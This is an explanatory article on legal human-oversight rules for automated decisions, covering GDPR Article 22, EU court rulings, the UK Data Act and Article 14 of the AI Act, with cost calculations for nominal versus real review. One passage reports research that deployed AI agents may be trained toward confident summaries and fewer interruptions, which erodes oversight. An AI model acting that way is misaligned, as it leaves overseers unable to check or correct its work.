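# Legal requirements for human oversight as limits on AI autonomy

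## What oversight rules require and how they could affect AI design

A human-oversight mandate is a legal or supervisory rule that requires a person to take, approve, review or be able to stop a decision made with an automated system. Such mandates apply in consumer credit, hiring, health insurance, platform work, driver assistance and online payments, among other fields. Two of the best known come from the EU. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Lawmakers mostly defend these rules as protection for the people affected by the decisions. The rules also influence which AI systems companies buy, because human review costs money.

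Suppose a self-employed electrician applies for a car loan, and the income on her tax return does not match her bank deposits. One bank uses an autonomous design, a system built to complete the task without asking a person. The system factors the mismatch into a score, refuses the loan and sends the letter within a minute. Another bank uses an escalation-preferring design, a system built to ask a person when it is uncertain, when stakes are high or when an action is outside its authority. This system stops at the mismatch and passes the file to a loan officer, who calls the electrician, learns that a large customer paid late, and grants the loan. Escalation means handing a case to a person in this way, before anything takes effect.

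A third bank also runs an autonomous system, but employs a clerk to approve every output. The clerk sees the word "refuse", clicks to approve it, and has the next file open ten seconds later. The electrician gets the letter the system would have sent anyway, but the bank's records show that a person approved it. This is a nominal sign-off, meaning an approval by someone who lacks the time, information, authority or incentive to reach a different result.

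### Why buyers may prefer systems that do not ask

An autonomous system looks like the best financial choice for a bank because it answers loan applicants immediately, at any hour, without a loan officer. Autonomy is even more attractive in AI agents, which don't only produce text but carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages or making payments. Customers buy agents largely so that they can stop supervising the work. Oversight therefore costs money to set up and can also undermine what *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls the "core value proposition" of an agent.

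Developers design agents to meet similar measures. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) observes that developers judge agents largely by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat oversight as separate from system quality. An agent that pauses for an answer scores lower on speed and throughput even when it was right to pause. The paper also describes how the preference for autonomy could reinforce itself. Companies often evaluate deployed agents by task completion and user approval. When a tired user approves quickly, the approval counts as a success, and further training then favours confident summaries and fewer interruptions. The paper presents this loop as a possibility, though it cites early evidence for one part of it, that users may like a system less when its design curbs overreliance.

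Buyers pay for errors as well as labour, though, and this creates a market for systems that ask for human input. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four families of AI models on six document tasks that financial firms do every day, including extracting fund terms, screening names and reconciling statements. He calculated how much of the output a person would have to check to keep the remaining errors within 1%. When a tool stated no confidence in its answers, the reviewer couldn't tell which ones to check and had to check them all. When the tool had to cite its sources and state a confidence for each item, the share to be checked fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Accuracy fell from 96.2% to 94.8%, so the gain came entirely from letting the reviewer skip about half the checking.

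Even without a mandate, then, a system that flags doubtful cases can be the cheaper product for a bank that actually checks its output. The flags have no value to the bank with the ten-second clerk, because nobody there would check the flagged cases. Flags also vary in quality. Ahuja found that stated confidence on summaries of real fund filings separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (0.520 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), though he describes his sample as modest.

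Mandates could push this market in either direction. According to the shielding claim, a mandate keeps escalation-preferring systems from losing customers to autonomous ones. If every bank must have a person look at doubtful loans, an autonomous system no longer saves the loan officer's salary, and banks have a reason to buy a system that sends the officer the right files with the mismatch already marked. According to the nominal sign-off claim, banks respond to the same mandate by keeping the autonomous system and hiring the clerk to sign off on its decisions, which leaves both the electrician and the vendor of the escalation-preferring system no better off.

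Many writers suspect that human oversight usually amounts to a signature. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) refers to "fictional human oversight", and a post on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2025) warns that EU technology law often risks producing the appearance of oversight without its substance. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which enforces data protection rules in the EU's own institutions, describes two such cases in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019), a system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many passed them on without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. In Poland, between 2014 and 2019, job-centre advisers could override an algorithm that sorted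 unemployed people into three categories of support, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

Both were public bodies with no competitors. Evidently, a volume target or a manager who dislikes exceptions is enough to make sign-off nominal, even without market pressure. A bank with faster rivals has those pressures and a commercial motive as well.

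### In the loop, on the loop

Writers on human oversight use the terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" loosely. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an output or action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person monitors it and can intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sharpens the distinction by asking what happens if the person does nothing. The output is blocked if the human is in the loop, but goes ahead by default if the human is on the loop and doesn't redirect it. For example, a system that acts after thirty seconds unless somebody objects has a human on the loop, even if its screen looks like that of a system that waits for approval.

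A person can be in the loop or on the loop without thinking about the decision. By this definition, the clerk who spends ten seconds on each letter is fully in the loop, since no letter leaves without the clerk's click. Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone whom the organisation has prepared to monitor the system and placed where intervention can substantially reduce risk. They conclude that a capable person on the loop can protect people better than a perfunctory reviewer in it, and that if a law requires only that a person take part in the decision, a perfunctory reviewer easily satisfies it. To judge whether the person's input is meaningful, Wagner et al. (2025) would want to know which options the person has, what data they see, whether they have enough time, and what accountability and liability attach to their decision.

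Even a well-placed reviewer may defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, and experiments have found it in experienced radiologists. When an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS regards the process as equivalent to an automated one and borrows the term "quasi-automation" to describe it. Other reviewers reject the machine's suggestions on principle, which the French data-protection authority, CNIL (2024), calls aversion bias. Users who must approve an agent's steps one after another develop what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

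### What brings the person in

Oversight mandates differ in the event that brings a person into the process, and five such triggers cover most of them.

A rule may require a person to approve every decision, so that a lender can neither grant nor refuse a loan until someone has approved the outcome. The GDPR's wording on solely automated decisions can be read this way within its scope, and rules that make a payer confirm an online payment work similarly. Under such a rule, the escalation-preferring system loses its main advantage, because an officer sees every file whether or not the system flagged it. The system can still save the officer a few minutes by marking the mismatch.

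Other rules require human review only for refusals and let approvals go out automatically, as in American rules that require a doctor to sign off on health insurance denials. This saves a good deal of labour, but it selects cases by outcome rather than difficulty. A person must review the refusal of a hopeless loan application, but not a doubtful approval that may leave the borrower with a debt she cannot repay.

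A third kind of rule requires human review when the person affected by a decision complains. The GDPR also contains a right of this sort. The autonomous system decides and notifies the applicant, and an officer reopens the file if the applicant objects. The amount of review depends on how many people know they may object and think it worth the trouble. A bank can comply by buying the autonomous system and staffing a complaints desk. It has a reason to prefer escalation only if complaints become so frequent or expensive that catching bad refusals beforehand costs less.

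Article 14 of the AI Act requires a standing ability to intervene. Someone must be able to monitor the system and stop or override it, but no particular decision needs approval. Autonomous designs can meet such a rule if the stop works, but with agents it may not. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that people struggle to oversee agents working at superhuman speed and scale, and that emergency switches and rollbacks may fail, especially once an agent has taken an irreversible action. A person can prevent an irreversible payment only if the system waits before making it, as an escalation-preferring system does. This kind of rule could therefore protect escalation-preferring designs if regulators insisted that people actually be able to intervene in time.

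Finally, a supervisor may examine the organisation's process rather than individual decisions, as bank supervisors do when they review how a lender tests and monitors its models. The bank then chooses where to put its people and has to justify the choice. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes a kind of evidence that would suit this kind of supervision. Its method measures the success rate of human review or states it as an assumption, and reports reliability, oversight burden and operating cost for a specific combination of people and machine.

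None of the five uses the system's own uncertainty as the trigger for human oversight, although an escalation-preferring design responds to that uncertainty. A mandate usually does no more than leave room for such a trigger. Engineering and policy advice, by contrast, strongly favours selective review. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) would let routine work within declared limits proceed without review and keep review for cases where human judgment materially affects the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) considers it impossible for people to approve every action of an agent on a long task. It would set the points of intervention by risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relax them as the agent demonstrates reliability. A checklist from the EDPS (2026) calls for formal and robust oversight where the risk to people's rights is high and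 accepts lighter approaches elsewhere.

### What a real review costs

A rough calculation with illustrative figures shows why room for selection matters so much. A bank makes 100,000 loan decisions a year, and an hour of a reviewer's time costs 40 euros. A real review takes 10 minutes and costs 6.67 euros, while a ten-second approval costs 0.11 euros. The hourly rate is slightly high for Europe. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, put average labour costs in 2025 at 34.9 euros an hour in the EU and 38.2 in the euro area, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus remains at lower end of EU labour market despite cost rise* (2026).

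| Arrangement | Real reviews a year | Labour cost per decision | Labour cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, no person | 0 | €0 | €0 |
| Ten-second approval of every output | 0 | €0.11 | about €11,000 |
| Real review of the 15% of cases escalated | 15,000 | €1.00 | €100,000 |
| Real review of every case | 100,000 | €6.67 | about €667,000 |

If a mandate rules out the top row, the bank chooses between real review and the clerk's sign-off. Real review is cheaper when the expected sanctions for cheating, plus the cost of the errors it would prevent, exceed the difference in labour costs. That difference is N(er − s), where N is the number of decisions, e is the share that get a real review, r is the cost of each review and s is the cost of each sign-off. It is about 89,000 euros a year if the rule allows selective escalation and the system escalates 15% of cases, and about 656,000 euros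 if every case needs a real review.

Both thresholds change in proportion to the wage; at the EU average they are about 78,000 and 572,000 euros. The share of escalated cases matters more. Fifteen per cent is optimistic compared with Ahuja's 49%, at which the threshold would be about 316,000 euros. If the rule covered only refusals and the bank refused 30% of applicants, the threshold would be about 197,000 euros, assuming that the clerk in the cheaper arrangement also signs only refusals.

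Official estimates have assumed far less reviewing than this. In its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that the time users spend on human oversight would cost roughly 5,000 to 8,000 euros a year, depending on the use case. At the rates above, that would pay for between 750 and 1,200 real reviews, and it would not cover the cost of the ten-second clicks at this bank.

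The calculation also counts only the bank's own losses from errors. If the bank wrongly refuses the electrician, it loses some interest, but she may lose a month's work. If most of the harm falls on applicants, avoiding errors saves the bank little, so sanctions have to make up nearly all of the threshold.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, set out a more general version of the problem. Let a be the share of actions that an agent takes without review, c the cost of reviewing one action and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action. The expected cost per action is then

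T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

where β captures the way errors spread through later actions that nobody reviewed either. If errors do not spread (β = 0), the cheapest policy is all or nothing: review everything when h exceeds c, and nothing when it does not. If they do spread and h is below c, the best share is a* = (c − h)/(2βh), or full autonomy where that comes out above 1. With β at 1.5 and harm at about three tenths of the review cost, the operator should leave 78% of actions unreviewed. With harm at eight tenths, the figure drops to 8%. The parameters are invented, as the book acknowledges, and nobody has measured them in a working deployment. The shape of the result still supports selective review over either extreme for low-stakes actions, and full review where one mistake costs more than checking for it.

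Darapaneni and colleagues treat a legal duty to review as a constraint that sets the variable *a* in their model to zero, whatever the costs. The firm then pays a "shadow price", the saving it gives up by complying, and they expect it to lobby to lower that price. Their model leaves out the clerk who carries out the review. If a firm can satisfy the letter of the duty for 0.11 euros a decision, doing so is a cheaper way to escape the shadow price than lobbying.

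Moving from selective to universal review adds 85,000 reviews and about 567,000 euros a year, all for files that the system did not flag as doubtful. If the system sorts well, those reviews find few errors. They may also make the other reviews worse. *Agent-Native Applications* notes that frequent or hurried approval requests can degrade the quality of review. The case for having a person review every decision is strongest where the system sorts badly, as with the fund summaries whose stated confidence was close to worthless. A selective rule would then send the wrong files to the officer, and only a full review would catch the errors in the files it left out.

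Outside such cases, a rule that requires a person in every decision works against shielding. A system that can identify the files needing a human gains no advantage, because the bank must pay for 100,000 reviews whichever system it buys. The rule also raises the amount the bank saves each year through nominal sign-off, from about 89,000 euros to 656,000. Leaving aside the cost of errors, if a regulator has a one-in-twenty chance each year of catching the ten-second clerk, the fine needed to make real review cheaper is about 1.8 million euros under the selective rule and about 13 million under the universal rule.

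## The GDPR right against solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives everyone a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as whether she will repay a loan. A French law of 1978 had already restricted decisions based only on an automated profile of a person, and the EU's Data Protection Directive took up the idea in 1995.

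The electrician's refusal letter meets each part of that definition. The bank made a decision about her, and no person took part in it. The effect is serious enough, because the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of what the article covers. The article does not cover most online advertising, since seeing one advertisement rather than another rarely changes much in a person's life.

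A bank may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant has given explicit consent. A bank that relies on contract or consent must offer safeguards that at least let the applicant obtain human intervention from the bank, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must also contain suitable safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health.

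Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 is a right that people must invoke or a ban that binds companies from the start. If applicants have to invoke the right, the bank with the autonomous system can refuse loans and wait for objections. If the article is a ban, the bank needs one of the exceptions before it makes its first automated decision. The EU's data protection authorities read it as a ban, and the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, agreed in 2023. A person must therefore take part in the decision if no exception applies, and must be available afterwards if the bank relies on the contract or consent exception.

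The exceptions for contracts and consent are harder to rely on than they look. In their guidelines on automated decisions (WP251, revised February 2018), the authorities accept the contract exception only if the company can show that no less intrusive method would work. Their example is an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and may need software to produce a shortlist. A bank would find this harder to show if a competitor employs loan officers. In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, July 2023), the Court interpreted a related GDPR provision on contracts as requiring the processing to be "objectively indispensable" to the contract. Consent is also hard to rely on because it must be free, and an applicant who can only get a loan by accepting an automated decision has little choice.

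### A person as the way out

Article 22 covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so a decision in which a person took part is outside its scope. A bank that doubts whether the article's exceptions apply can therefore try to avoid the article altogether by involving a person. On a literal reading, the bank could escape both the ban and the safeguards by having a clerk spend ten seconds on each decision, at a cost of 0.11 euros.

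The GDPR also obliges companies to tell people when they use automated decisions of this kind, and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the bank maintains that the clerk decides, it doesn't regard itself as bound by those duties. The electrician then receives an ordinary refusal, with no notice that a machine produced it and no special right to have a person look again. The clerk's nominal sign-off therefore leaves her worse off than open automation would. It also makes the practice harder to discover, because the people best placed to complain don't know that a machine made the decision.

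Under the WP251 guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. Human involvement counts only if it is more than a "token gesture", which means the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. By contrast, a decision is not solely automated if the system produces what amounts to a recommendation and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account before deciding.

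The clerk fails this test because ten seconds is too short to consider all the relevant data. The clerk may also have no power to grant a loan that the system refused. The loan officer who phones the electrician passes because the officer considers the late payment by the electrician's customer, which the system didn't have. Courts have applied a similar standard outside lending, including in the Dutch judgments on Uber and Ola drivers.

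The test is hard to enforce because a job description can show a reviewer's authority but not how much they influence decisions in practice. Under WP251, companies should use their data protection impact assessments, the risk analyses that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing, to record the degree of human involvement in decisions. Although the company writes this record itself, it gives regulators a starting point.

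### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The Court of Justice took a different approach to the problem in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023). SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells the resulting score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority took no action against SCHUFA, so OQ sued, and a court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the Court of Justice.

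The Court considered three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. The second condition was met because calculating a score of this kind is profiling. The third depended on how lenders used the score, and according to the Wiesbaden court, a poor score led the lender to refuse in almost all cases. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

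The Court treated the decision as made at the earlier point where the outcome was settled in practice, so it did not matter whether an employee at the lender signed the refusal.

The court's main reason was that two companies could otherwise have avoided Article 22 by splitting the work between them. If only the lender's act had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have owed OQ no explanation, and the lender could not have explained the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

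The judgment's test is weak partly because it sets no numerical threshold for "draws strongly". It also makes the agency's obligations depend on how its customers behave, which the agency may not know. After the ruling, SCHUFA announced that, according to overwhelming feedback from its customers, the score was important but not usually the only decisive factor. Lenders have good reason to give that answer, which an agency has little reason to check.

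The case also involved two separate companies, whereas many AI systems produce recommendations for employees of the firm that runs them. The reasoning does not seem to depend on this separation. If a bank's own system recommends refusal and its staff follow the recommendation in almost all cases, they draw on it as strongly as OQ's lender drew on the score. WP251 leads to the same result because its test is whether the employee had any actual influence. The two tests could give different results when a careful reviewer agrees with a very good system nearly every time. The result under WP251 would depend on what the reviewer did, while a test based on how closely outcomes follow the score could treat the decision as if no one had reviewed it.

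### What the company has to explain

It is hard to contest a decision without knowing why the company made it. The Court addressed this problem in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. Austrian authorities and courts had already told the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, so the dispute was about how much it had to explain.

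The Court held that the customer can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't use either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For example, the electrician could be told that the bank would have granted the loan if the deposits had matched the tax return.

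If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on each side. National law can't bypass this weighing by excluding trade secrets from the right of access altogether.

This ruling makes an autonomous design more demanding, because the bank must be able to trace the system's results to particular facts about a particular applicant, even months later. An escalation-preferring system already produces part of that explanation, because it has to identify the doubtful fact before it can pass the file on. The advantage is modest, though, since vendors can add such explanations to an autonomous product without adding any human review.

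The Austrian authority was one of two that took decisions in this area in 2025. In September it ruled on KSV1870, an Austrian credit agency, in the case of a customer whom a company had rejected within about a minute. It treated the agency's scoring as an automated decision, in line with *SCHUFA*. The speed of the rejection is useful evidence, because an authority can argue for years about whether an employee had real influence, but a time stamp showing that nobody could have read the file is hard to explain away. There would be similar time stamps for a clerk who handles 100,000 cases a year at ten seconds each.

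In the same month, the Hamburg authority fined a financial company about 492,000 euros for failing to explain its automated decisions adequately, not for using them. The company had used them to refuse credit cards to several applicants with good credit records, who then asked for the reasons.

For a bank that makes 100,000 loan decisions a year, a real review of every file costs about 656,000 euros a year more than the clerk's nominal sign-off. Paying a fine of 492,000 euros every year would still be cheaper. A real review of only the 15% of files that are doubtful costs 89,000 euros a year more than the clerk, so the same fine would make that review worthwhile if the bank expected at least an 18% chance of being fined each year. The GDPR allows much larger fines for breaches of Article 22, up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law therefore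 allows fines large enough to make nominal sign-off unprofitable, but it is unclear how often authorities will look for it.

### Assumptions about the reviewer

WP251 describes what a reviewer must be able to do. The EDPS's 2025 report on human oversight examines whether people in that role can do it, and finds many common assumptions about how people monitor automated systems too optimistic. Organisations tend to assume that a person overseeing a system will notice when it goes wrong and will be willing and able to step in. The Polish job-centre advisers, for example, might well have passed the first half of the WP251 test, authority, since they could override the algorithm. They would have had more trouble with the second half, real influence, because their managers discouraged overrides.

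Quasi-automation, in which an employee defers to the machine, is even harder to detect when the employee has the time and authority to overrule it, because organisational charts and time stamps would not reveal it. A regulator would have to compare what reviewers decide when they see the system's advice with what they decide when they don't, and regulators seldom run such experiments.

The EDPS's 2026 checklist for human intervention matches oversight to risk. This is sensible advice for an institution designing a process, but Article 22 has no such scale. A decision with a significant effect is either solely automated or not, so if a company reviews only the riskiest fifth of these decisions, the rest are still solely automated. The checklist does not bind banks, though it may persuade a national authority.

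### The attempt to loosen the article

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the first two paragraphs of Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the proposed wording. The proposal replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three existing conditions was met. It also specified that the contract condition would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

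EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A ban with three exceptions logically allows the same decisions as a permission with three conditions, but the change could still have mattered in court because judges usually read exceptions to a ban narrowly.

The addition to the contract condition would have changed more. At present, a bank that relies on this condition has to explain why a loan officer couldn't have made the decision. Under the proposal, it would no longer need to. The accompanying recital, a non-binding explanation of the law's purpose, said a company could fully automate a decision even if a person could also make it. It said the company should still choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions, but it did not include human review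 among the options to compare.

The proposal did not change the third paragraph of the article, so applicants would have kept their rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

The autonomous bank would have gained the most from the reform, since it could have relied on contract for all of its decisions. The bank that escalates doubtful files would have gained as well. Under the present strict reading, it will struggle to show that automation is necessary for 85% of its decisions if its loan officers can decide the other 15%. The bank with the clerk would have lost its reason to employ the clerk, because it could have automated its decisions openly rather than pretend that a person made them. The reform would probably have led to fewer empty signatures and more openly automated decisions, with safeguards that applicants knew about. It would also have removed most of the legal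 pressure to involve a person before the decision is made.

Member states did not accept the proposed changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) lists the article's new structure among the changes that appear to have been dropped from the Council's first compromise text, and welcomes this. By June 2026 the Council had reached its fourth draft, and some governments complained that it no longer simplified enough. The Council of the EU's *Presidency Note* (2026) responds with a long list of the simplifications that remained in the GDPR part, from cookie rules to a longer deadline for reporting data breaches. The list does not mention automated decisions, so the change was probably still missing from the fourth draft, since the Presidency had good reason to include any simplification that businesses wanted. The note also argues that simplification should not lead to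 substantive revision of the GDPR's core principles.

The Council had expected to agree on a position at the end of June, but the item was taken off the agenda after Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from a Czech technology association. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The German objections he describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

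The accounts of what the governments agreed do not mention Article 22. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the mandate keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data, adds rules on pseudonymised data, and gives companies more room to use sensitive data for biometric checks and AI training. White mentions no change to the rules on automated decisions. Given this and the earlier drafts, the Council will very likely enter negotiations wanting to keep Article 22 as it stands.

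Parliament has not yet adopted a position, and Rudl reports that one is due in February 2027. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June 2026. The draft largely preserves the safeguards on automated decision-making that the civil liberties committee had proposed in an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). It could still change a good deal. For its *Ranking* of members of Parliament, the privacy organisation noyb counted and graded more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR and ePrivacy parts of the package. Once Parliament has voted, it will negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission, so the Commission's version could be restored in a compromise. Until the law changes, the 2016 wording applies.

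### The British alternative

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR, including Article 22, after leaving the EU, but has since loosened the article in a way that EU governments resisted in their own law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A company may now take significant decisions by solely automated means on nearly any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, not just contract, consent or a specific law. Tight restrictions remain only for decisions based on sensitive data.

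For all these decisions, the company must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards are close to the EU's, but they are the main protection in Britain, whereas the EU has them in addition to a ban.

The Act also puts part of WP251's interpretation into law. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. The clerk's click does not seem to count as meaningful involvement. But a minister can issue regulations specifying which kinds of involvement do count. These could require that the reviewer have a minimum amount of time and information, or they could allow something close to a click.

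A British bank gains less than a German one from having a clerk nominally sign off on automated decisions, because it no longer needs the sign-off to avoid a ban. The sign-off could at most spare it from having to provide the safeguards. British law therefore also gives a bank hardly any reason to have a person review a doubtful file before the decision letter goes out.

### Fifteen per cent or all of them

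The bank with 100,000 decisions a year can now compare its options under Article 22. If it again refuses 30% of applicants, and one in twenty of those refused asks for human intervention where the bank has to offer it, it will carry out 1,500 reviews a year. At the same 6.67 euros for a real review, these will cost about 10,000 euros.

| Arrangement | Solely automated if any approval by a person counts | Solely automated under WP251 | Labour cost a year |
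|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, with review on request | 100% | 100% | about €10,000 |
| Recommendation on every case, ten-second approval | 0% | 100% | about €11,000 |
| Escalation of 15% to a real review | 85% | 85% | €100,000, plus any reviews on request |
| Recommendation on every case, real review | 0% | 0% | about €667,000 |

On the literal reading, the article favours a system that only makes recommendations over one that decides most cases itself and escalates the rest. A bank that buys the first kind and adds a clerk puts all 100,000 decisions outside the article's scope for 11,000 euros. A bank that escalates 15% of its files spends nine times as much on staff, and its other 85,000 decisions still need an exception, a notice and an explanation.

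Under WP251 and *SCHUFA*, the clerk no longer provides a legal advantage, but neither does escalation, because under Article 22 a careful human review of the 15,000 hardest cases doesn't make the 85,000 automated decisions more lawful. The escalating and autonomous systems now both depend on the contract exception for most of their decisions. If the exception holds, the autonomous bank is compliant at a tenth of the cost. If it fails, both are in breach, and only a real review of every case, at 667,000 euros, is safe.

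The right to human intervention is unlikely to make escalation worthwhile for a bank, even though catching bad refusals early leaves fewer to reopen. Review on request would take as much staff time as escalation only if 15,000 people, or half of everyone refused, asked for it. If a contested case takes half an hour because the applicant brings new documents, the break-even point falls to 5,000 people, or one in six. Even 5,000 requests seems unlikely, since many applicants have never heard of the right.

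Escalation is worthwhile if the bank changes which cases it escalates. Suppose the system grants clear cases automatically and sends every intended refusal to an officer. Officers would then review 30,000 cases, at a cost of 200,000 euros. The article still covers the automatic approvals, because they are decisions with legal effects, but people who got their loan don't complain about how the decision was made. Every applicant with a grievance would have had a real review. A bank that is unsure whether an exception applies could reasonably pay for this, although officers still wouldn't examine doubtful approvals.

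A system that escalates doubtful cases also helps a bank prove that its reviewers have real influence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful officer would reverse the system in 20% of the doubtful cases and 1% of the rest. If the officer sees only the doubtful cases, the override rate, which is the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, is 20%. If the same officer reviews all 100,000 files with the same care, the rate falls below 4%, and the bank's records start to resemble those of the lenders in *SCHUFA*, who followed a bad score in almost all cases. An authority that relied on override rates alone would therefore wrongly suspect the bank with the more thorough review of rubber-stamping, so it would also need to look at the time spent on each file and at what the officer consulted.

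## Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR binds the bank that refuses a loan, whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies first to the company that built the bank's software. The Act calls this company the provider because it develops the system and places it on the market, and calls the bank the deployer because it uses the system. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use, and the deployer must assign people to do so. The Act's high-risk category includes systems used for credit scoring, hiring, exam grading and assessing claims for public benefits.

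According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, part of its online edition of the Act, oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A more autonomous system therefore needs stronger oversight, which is the closest the article comes to placing a burden on autonomy. The provider can choose to build the measures into the system, describe measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The article requires a system to wait for a person's approval only if it identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features.

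### Five abilities and a CV-screening system

The fourth paragraph lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Software that screens job applications is a good test of what these requirements achieve in practice. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes how such software usually works. The software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into a form it can compare, then scores and ranks the applicants to produce a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision, but only among the people on the shortlist, so everyone else is rejected on the ranking alone.

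Suppose a retailer receives 10,000 applications over 20 working days. The system shortlists 500 people and prepares refusals for the other 9,500, which go out after 48 hours unless a recruiter intervenes. The retailer would need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR to refuse people this way. The provider could still give the recruiter all five abilities listed in Article 14 without the system ever requesting the recruiter's input.

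First, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. The provider can supply a manual with error rates for different kinds of job and a dashboard that shows, for example, a sudden rise in rejections of applicants over 50.

The people overseeing a high-risk AI system must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The provider doesn't have to prevent the bias or show that users resist it. A provider of recruitment software could arguably satisfy the wording with a line above the candidate ranking reminding recruiters that scores can be wrong.

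Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly. The provider can help by adding a panel that lists the main reasons for each score, such as a missing forklift licence.

The fourth ability is to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. For example, a button that moves a refused applicant to the shortlist lets the overseer reverse the system's output.

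Finally, overseers must be able to intervene or bring the system to a halt in a safe state. A pause button that holds back every unsent refusal would meet this requirement.

The recruiter now has good monitoring tools on screen but no particular reason to use them. If the retailer pays for an hour of monitoring a day, at the bank example's rate of 40 euros an hour, the whole round costs 800 euros. A rival that prefers escalation would hold back the doubtful refusals until a recruiter had read them, which would take ten minutes each.

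| Workflow | Intended refusals that a recruiter properly reads | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals go out after 48 hours, one hour of monitoring a day | at most 120 | €800 |
| System holds back 1,500 doubtful refusals | 1,500 | €10,000 |
| Recruiter reads every intended refusal | 9,500 | about €63,000 |

All three workflows can use the same dashboard, panel and buttons, so a regulator couldn't distinguish them with a checklist of features and would have to rely on the word "effectively". It could point out that 475 refusals a day leave the recruiter under eight seconds for each, less than the bank's clerk spends. The provider could reply that the article requires people to oversee the system, not each of its outputs, and that an hour is enough to notice a suspicious pattern. The provider would be partly right, because a pattern of refusing older applicants is easier to see on a dashboard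 than in individual files. But the recruiter won't find individual errors, such as the applicant whose forklift licence the software couldn't read because she had attached it as a photograph.

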